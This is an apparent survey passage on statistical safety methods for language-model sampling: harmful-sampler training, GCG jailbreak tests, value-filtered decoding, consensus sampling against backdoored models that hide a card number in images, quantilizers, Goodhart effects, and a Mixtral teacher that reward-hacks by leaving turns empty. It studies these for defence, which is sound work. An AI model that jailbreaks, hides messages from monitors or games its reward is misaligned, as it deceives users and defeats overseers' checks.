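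The researchers found that giving the second loss too much weight considerably reduced the average return, although removing rare outputs should reduce it very little. Under a KL penalty of strength β, conditioning the optimal model on harmlessness lowers the average return by β · (−ln(1 − ε)), where ε is the probability of a bad answer before conditioning. For the larger model, β was 2, so if the optimal model gave bad answers 0.3% of the time, the drop would be 0.006 points on a reward scale that runs from about −10 to 10. Any larger drop comes from imprecise training, since lowering the probability of bad texts also changes the probability of similar but acceptable ones.

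They also attacked the chat models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens to append to a request so that the model complies. They used ten harmful requests, with 250 search steps each, and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. This test is strict, because a model must give a bad answer less than about once in 10,000 times, even on the optimised prompt, to keep the chance of a successful attack below 10%. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but with only ten requests the evidence is weak.

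RePULSe did best when more ordinary training would have helped little. With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind the methods that had twice as many updates. A model that is already very safe may also produce too few bad outputs for the sampler to learn from. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the method works for frontier models. If it does, the developer will have to guard the sampler, because it is trained to be harmful.

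### Steering with the predicted chance of a safe answer

Einbinder and colleagues leave the model unchanged and filter its tokens instead. Their method, value-filtered decoding, uses c(h) from the exact rule for choosing tokens, here the chance that an answer beginning with h will end up safe. The method draws the next token v from the model and accepts it if c(hv) is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise it draws again. Accepted tokens keep their relative probabilities:

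p(v | h) ∝ a(v | h) · 1[c(hv) ≥ τ].

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the chances of a safe answer after them are 0.99, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Exact conditioning | 84.2% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| Value filter with τ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% |

Exact conditioning adjusts every token's probability a little and still allows the third token, because it can still lead to a safe answer. The value filter removes the third token but leaves the ratio between the other two tokens' probabilities unchanged. If all three tokens had a chance above 0.5 of leading to a safe answer, the filter would change nothing.

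If the values of c are exact, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt, and the chance of a safe answer never falls below τ during generation. Once an answer is complete, c is either 0 or 1, so only safe answers can pass the last check. After accepting a token, the filter can always accept another, because c(h) is the average of c(hv) over the next tokens v, so at least one of them has a value no lower than c(h). Only the first step can fail, which happens when every possible first token leaves the chance of a safe answer below τ.

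The main theorem limits needless interventions, which are changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. If P is the share of the model's answers that are safe, the share of safe answers that the filter would alter is at most

τ/(1 − τ) · (1 − P)/P.

(Einbinder and colleagues state the last factor as an average over prompts, which simplifies to this.) When 99% of answers are safe and τ = 0.5, the filter alters at most about 1% of the safe ones. The proof uses the odds of harm, which change as an answer gets longer. Among answers that turn out safe, these odds, divided by their starting value, behave like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and the chance that such wealth ever grows k-fold is at most 1/k. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they must grow 99-fold before c falls to 0.5, which happens in at most one safe answer in 99.

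In practice, nobody knows c exactly, so the researchers trained a small network to predict it from the model's internal activity. Using these predictions invalidates the guarantees. The researchers restored the limit on needless interventions by using a separate set of safe answers to choose the threshold. This guarantee holds for prompts similar to those in the set, but an attacker's prompts may be different. No comparable guarantee covers harm, so the chance of a safe answer depends on how accurate the predictions are.

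The experiments used three open models with up to about eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmless answers on three safety datasets. For comparison, it includes Controlled Decoding, which raises the probability of tokens with higher predicted value. The last column is the share of safe answers that the chosen threshold was allowed to alter.

| Dataset | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Safe answers it may alter |
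|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The value filter cut the odds of harm by a factor of 2 to 4.5. These gains are less impressive because the filter may also have changed about half or more of the answers that needed no change (last column). Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest setting the researchers tested, so the table does not compare the two methods at their best. The value filter still did better in almost every case when the researchers added random noise to the predictions.

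Across a range of settings, the value filter kept answers closer to the original model's than the other steering methods did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as theirs and sometimes better. As steering became stronger, safe answers lost helpfulness under the other methods but lost little under the value filter. These results may be overstated because the same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the answers. The predictor may have learned the Llama model's mistakes, which the evaluation would then count as successes.

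A developer can combine the value filter with a filter on finished texts. With the error rates assumed earlier, the filter on finished texts would reduce harm much more than the value filter, but it has to discard whole answers or refuse, whereas the value filter can steer an answer in a safer direction after a few words.

### Harm that no filter can detect

A model could hide a stolen password in an ordinary image, or a security hole in a long program, in ways that are provably hard to detect by inspection. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this problem by comparing the probabilities that several models give to the same output. A model that hides a message in its output gives that output a far higher probability than models without the secret do.

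Consensus sampling takes k models, of which the developer assumes that at least s are safe without knowing which. It repeats the following steps up to R times:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a text from it.
2. Compute the probability of this text under all k models.
3. Return the text with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

If no text passes in R rounds, the system abstains.

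With three models and s = 2, a text to which the models assign probabilities of 0.8%, 1% and 1.2% passes 90% of the time. If one model assigns a text 50% and the others assign it 0.08% and 0.1%, it passes only about 0.5% of the time.

The probability of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a single round, the probability of returning a particular text is the average of its s smallest probabilities, because the average over all k models cancels. This cannot exceed the text's average probability under the s safest models, whatever probabilities the other models assign. Summing over all unsafe texts and all R rounds gives the bound. It holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody can recognise an unsafe text. Each further round adds risk, as redrawing after a filter's rejection does, so the system has to be able to abstain.

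The system would be useless if it abstained too often, and limiting how often it abstains requires stronger assumptions. A majority of the models must be safe, and the safe models must overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to many of the same texts. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, where 1 means identical distributions, the probability that the system abstains after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This bound is 35% for ten rounds and 1% for 44.

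Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources generated images normally, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 trials, the true rate of compromised images could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, as the researchers acknowledge. The two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, while the third gave all its probability to its own image.

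Different language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with text length. The method therefore suits short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no answers and chemical formulas, better than essays. It also works better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models and can leave fewer than s of them safe. Hidden messages can still leak slowly. Each answer reveals at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2 bits with three rounds, so leaking the 67 bits of the card number would take at least 34 answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the guarantee does not cover harms that come from a pattern across many outputs, such as social bias.

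*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a version of its algorithm that halves the abstention rate. The system keeps the rejected texts, and if every round fails, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the texts that came closest to passing. The proof of the original guarantee no longer applies to this version, because that proof depends on never returning a rejected text. With a single round, for example, a compromised text that the system has rejected would reach the user half the time.

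## When the criterion or the reference model is wrong

A sampler that matches its target distribution exactly will still produce bad texts if the criterion accepts them or if the reference model is unsafe to imitate. However, a developer can limit how much more probable any text becomes than it was under the reference model, and some target distributions have such a limit built in.

### Quantilizers and the 1/Z bound

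Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to AI systems that maximise a score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes a system that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The actions come from a reference distribution, such as a model of what a human would do. The quantilizer imitates the reference when q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

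*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule for quantilization. The threshold is the lowest score that texts exceed with a total probability of at most q under the reference model a. Each text x above the threshold gets probability a(x)/q, texts below it get zero, and the text at the threshold gets the remaining probability.

No text becomes more than 1/q times as probable. Texts above the threshold become exactly 1/q times as probable. Texts at or above the threshold have a total probability of at least q under a, so the part of q left over for the text x at the threshold is at most a(x). Dividing by q gives x a new probability of at most a(x)/q.

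For conditioning on any criterion b, the proof takes one line. Since b(x) is at most 1,

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z ≤ a(x) / Z.

The bound also holds for any set of texts, because we can sum both sides over the texts in the set. If a reference model writes a certain kind of harmful text once in a million outputs, conditioning on the top 1% can raise this rate to at most one in ten thousand. A service that answers a million requests would then produce, on average, up to 100 such texts instead of one.

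The same argument applies to average harm. If each text causes a non-negative amount of harm, the average under a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the average under the reference model, even if the developer doesn't know which texts are harmful.

With so little knowledge, no other rule offers a better guarantee. If a rule makes one text n times as probable as it was under the reference model, then in the worst case all of the reference model's average harm comes from that text, and the average harm grows n-fold. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest increase in any text's probability. Among all distributions that make no text more than 1/q times as probable as the reference model does, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it gives the best texts as much probability as the limit allows.

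A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Conditioning on the top 1% of outputs produces a distribution with a divergence of 4.61 nats from the reference model. Another distribution with the same divergence could give 38% of its probability to an output that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model.

The bound also weakens when a system makes several choices in a row. If it draws each of three steps from the top 1%, a particular sequence can become a million (100³) times as probable as it was under the reference model. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To get the guarantee for whole texts or tasks, a developer has to apply the threshold to the entire text or task, which makes sampling harder.

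### What the guarantee assumes

The bound on harm holds only if the score never underrates a text. Suppose a score misses a benefit of 1 in 99% of the reference model's texts and a harm of 99 in the remaining 1%. These hidden benefits and harms cancel out, so the reference model looks sound on average. But if the harmful texts have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 1% writes only those texts. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the reference model has any guarantee.

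Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a flawed score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but received points for being far to the right. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forwards but received points for leaning forwards. The third was pinball, where players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer did not want.

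The agents that maximised the flawed score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. The quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car game and in pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the theorem. The amount of data may explain part of this pattern, since the top 1% of the recordings was about 38 episodes for hopping, nine for the car and four for pinball.

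### Does more usefulness bring more danger?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that using a language model as the reference distribution for a quantilizer gains little. With a single sample, the quantilizer is about as safe and as capable as the people it imitates. Selecting the best of many samples makes it more capable but weakens the safety guarantee to the same degree, because it favours outputs that those people rarely produce. Such outputs may also come from more capable authors, or from something other than a human. In Jermyn's example, the model might imitate a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist.

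A commenter concedes in a reply that quantilizers do not make generative models safer. They are meant to be safer than systems that maximise a score directly, the commenter says, when the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough for the task. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off.

How strong Jermyn's objection is depends on whether harmful texts score well. After conditioning, their probability is

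a(harmful) · P(pass | harmful) / Z.

If harmful texts pass as often as all others, P(pass | harmful) equals Z and the share of harmful texts does not change. With Z = 1%, that share increases by the full factor of 100 only if every harmful text passes. Danger therefore rises in step with capability when the same property makes a text both useful and harmful, as with a detailed method for synthesising a virus. There is less reason to expect this for a task such as writing a clear summary.

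Jermyn's point about computation is harder to answer. Drawing from the top 1% takes about 100 samples and supplies only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection. A larger model might give a bigger improvement with the same amount of computation. The solution suggested in the reply is to train a second model on the selected outputs, which would avoid the repeated sampling but lose the exact bound.

Another comment says that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs can be arbitrarily large. The proof needs only a finite average cost under the reference model, but testing cannot establish that average without an upper limit on the cost. A text that appears once in a billion outputs will almost certainly be missing from a million samples, yet it could account for nearly all the average cost.

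### Faulty scores and the tails of their errors

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is a common statement of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out the implications for language models trained with a KL penalty and for conditioning.

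A text's score is s = v + e, where v is its true quality and e is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normally distributed error.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do little damage to a tilt. If the score s is the sum of the quality v and an error e, the factor exp(λs) splits into exp(λv) · exp(λe). The tilt therefore changes the distribution of v exactly as it would with a perfect score, and the errors only increase the KL divergence from the reference model. If v and e are both standard normal, λ = 2.67 raises the average quality to 2.67 with a divergence of 7.1 nats, half of which comes from raising the average error.

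Conditioning on the top 1% of the same scores raises the average score by 3.77. Half of this increase is true quality, so quality rises by 1.88, compared with 2.67 for a perfect score. In both cases, stronger selection keeps improving quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, if quality itself has no upper limit. They prove a similar result for conditioning as the threshold rises, under a slightly stronger assumption about the errors.

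When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The table shows three ways to raise the average score by at least 10 points by making texts with huge errors more common.

| Size of the error | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence |
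|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| Over 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats |
| Over 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats |

As the errors get larger, less probability is needed to produce the same gain, so the divergence falls towards zero. Average quality does not improve, because the texts with huge errors are no better than the others. With normally distributed errors, the first row would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats instead of 0.15.

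This result shows that such distributions exist, but training may never reach them, because no training run would sample a text with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Conditioning also fails if the errors have much heavier tails than the quality. With a threshold of 10, normally distributed quality alone would reach the threshold in fewer than one text in 10²³, but an error with the tail above would do so in one in 1,000. Almost every text that passes therefore does so because of an error. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the passing texts returns to that of the reference model.

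At realistic thresholds, the frequency of large errors matters most. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the score is exact, except that one text in 10,000 receives the highest score regardless of its quality.

| Share of texts kept | Errors among them | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| 0.05% | 20% | 2.89 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 1.98 |
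| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Keeping the top 0.1% works best among the thresholds in the table. Stricter thresholds produce worse outputs, even though those outputs have a higher average score.

For a tilt, the size of the mistaken score also matters. If that score is 10, the best tilt reaches an average quality of only 0.66, and at λ = 1 the mistaken texts already make up 57% of the output. A few extreme errors do much less damage under conditioning, because the 1/Z bound applies however high the mistaken score is.

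An upper limit on the reward gives a tilt some of the same protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no text becomes more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.01 the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to help. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting the reward can also distort the goal. If a trading system's rewards have a maximum and a minimum, gains or losses beyond those limits don't change its reward.

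The assumption that errors are independent of quality is probably false in practice, and assuming only that errors average zero at every level of quality is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scores of middling texts have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the scores of very good and very bad texts are exact. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling texts with large positive errors, even though the errors are light-tailed.

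### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a higher score starts to go with lower true quality. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, summarise the best-known measurements, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2022. Gao and colleagues used one reward function as the true goal and a simpler one, very similar on the reference model's outputs, to imitate it. They then optimised the simpler one and measured the true reward at different KL divergences from the reference model. The true reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve.

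The experiment needed an artificial "true" goal because nobody can compute human preferences exactly. The artificial goal can be measured exactly, but the KL divergence at which the curve turns depends on the two reward functions, so a developer can't use the curve to choose a safe KL divergence for another model.

Faria and Smith's 2025 best-of-n results show the same rise and fall on mathematics problems, which need no artificial goal because each answer is either right or wrong.

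Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed reward distributions in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed except in one ambiguous case, the larger model's scores for random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points.

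These tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though they measure rewards rather than errors and cover a tiny part of the possible texts. If so, heavy tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is a dependence between errors and quality, because texts that a reward model overrates may also have features people dislike. Limiting the divergence from the reference model can delay such a decline without removing its cause.

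### Staying close to an imitation

Everything so far has assumed that the reference model is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that even a very good imitation of trustworthy people may be a poor reference for a KL limit.

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted administrator never deletes a certain backup, but a model that imitates the administrator gives the deletion a probability of 0.1% because its training data was too limited to rule the deletion out. KL(administrator‖model) is then about 0.001 nats. A system that acts exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the administrator, because it sometimes deletes the backup.

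The argument continues in four steps:

1. In a new kind of situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what the people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can seek out these actions and make them common.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them, for instance "search for whatever yields the most reward".
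4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations gives simple behaviour more probability than complicated behaviour, so simple strategies are cheap in KL divergence.

The main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts using every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Any hypothesis about how the people behave can be modified to say "the same, but once an event E happens, pursue maximum reward". If E has never happened, both versions have predicted the past equally well, so the modified version's weight is still smaller than the original's only by a factor of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of extra bits in its program.

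The reward-seeking behaviour therefore has a KL divergence of at most k bits from the imitator. If the modification takes 100 bits, the bound is about 69 nats over the system's lifetime, however long it runs. The divergence comes from the switch, and after that the imitator assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing.

More training data helps very slowly. It makes more events familiar, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes a longer program to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

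The theorem becomes a safety problem only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, the system can find a strategy that earns it, and the KL limit is loose enough to let the system switch to that strategy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real language model performs Solomonoff induction, but they answer that a problem in such careful reasoning is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to Solomonoff induction.

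They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. A copy trained with PPO played a teacher, and the original played the student and served as the reference model. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the reference model at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

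With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student then did the same and received a neutral reward of 0.5 each time, and the empty turns left room for many more rewards. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, because after those, more empty turns were the expected continuation. With 10 nats, the teacher left its turns empty less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

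A limit of ten nats on divergence from the reference model allows a trained model to always show a behaviour that appears in only one in 22,000 of the reference model's episodes. The limit looks tighter when expressed per token, since ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats each. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from human behaviour than from the model of it. They therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

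The experiment supports the claim that training can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator doesn't rule out. It doesn't test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The reward also encouraged silence by giving half marks for an empty reply.

The same objection applies to conditioning. The 1/Z bound is relative to the imitator, which can still assign positive probability to an action that people would never take.

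Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, is worse. With a limit of 0.01, a system could choose a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the trusted people never choose it. Keeping the KL divergence finite at least prevents the system from choosing actions that the trusted people never choose.

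Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. If three hypotheses put an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, it gets 0%. The resulting probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help.

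If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Consensus sampling applies a related idea to a few existing models, and it also has to abstain when they disagree.

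### Asking a predictor for unlikely text

Some researchers want to use the reference model as a predictor without giving it any goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model as a model of the world that predicts which texts would turn up in its training data. A prompt then acts as evidence. If the prompt shows the start of a report by skilled researchers, the model infers what kind of world contains such a report and predicts the rest. Hubinger and colleagues suggest obtaining useful research, for example on AI safety, by having the model predict what humans would write.

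A developer can condition only on what such a model could observe. The developer can ask for a paper that claims to solve a problem, or one that experts appear to endorse, but not for one that is correct. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, as a real article with that title might. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, its output at least claimed to offer a solution. Nothing in the output shows whether this was the best the model could do. The model may also predict fiction or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making this less likely by adding more evidence, such as a date, a web address or later commentary.

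A more serious danger arises when a human would be very unlikely to write the requested text. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a document of the relevant kind coming from a malign AI. The table shows what the model should infer about the author of a text that meets the criterion.

| | Modest criterion | Extreme criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts that pass | 10% | 1 in a billion |
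| Malign AI texts that pass | 50% | 1% |
| Passing texts written by the AI | 5 in a million | 91% |

Perfect conditioning produces this result. The 1/Z bound does not prevent it, because when Z is around 10⁻⁸ the bound allows a roughly 90-million-fold increase in probability. The danger also grows as AI systems write more of the world's text, because the model should then assign a higher probability to an AI author even before conditioning.

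Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the condition to describe humans who do the work without AI. They are undecided between asking for texts from the future and texts from an imagined present. Advanced research is more plausible in the future, but so are malign AI systems. In the present, the same research would be so surprising that the model might infer a strange explanation for it. Another suggestion is to remove from the training data the information that makes the condition implausible, although the model might then learn to predict the filtering.

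Requests for modest improvements avoid most of this problem. In the example, asking for the best tenth of human work raises the AI's share only from one in a million to five in a million. The approach becomes risky when the developer asks for something that humans have hardly ever produced, which is also when it would be most valuable.

### Whether feedback training conditions the model

Hubinger and colleagues list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a predictor. They find it plausible that many models trained on human feedback still work as predictors, but they are uncertain whether this is the best way to understand them. If the hypothesis is right, a chat assistant predicts text by an author whose writing people rate highly. Developers would then have to ask which authors fit that description, since both an honest expert and someone skilled at telling raters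 what they want to hear do.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) rederives the exponential tilt as the optimum. If the reward has an upper limit, a random filter could also produce this tilt, which supports the hypothesis.

In practice, training and filtering can still behave differently. If a text has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, a filter that draws 100 texts has at most a one in ten million chance of drawing it. Training takes many small steps and samples from the updated model after each one, so it can gradually reach texts that the reference model would almost never produce. Reward flaws that would hardly ever affect a filter can therefore matter in training.

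The hypothesis also implies that no correct answer becomes rarer when the criterion is yes-or-no. This did not hold in Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiments for GRPO without a KL penalty, which solved fewer problems than the reference model. GRPO with a KL penalty avoided this loss but stayed far from the optimum.

Neither model had the distribution that exact conditioning would give. They might still work internally as predictors of some other kind of author, but comparing output probabilities cannot show whether they do. The 1/Z bound is not guaranteed to hold for a model trained this way. To guarantee it, a developer would have to sample from the reference model and filter the outputs.
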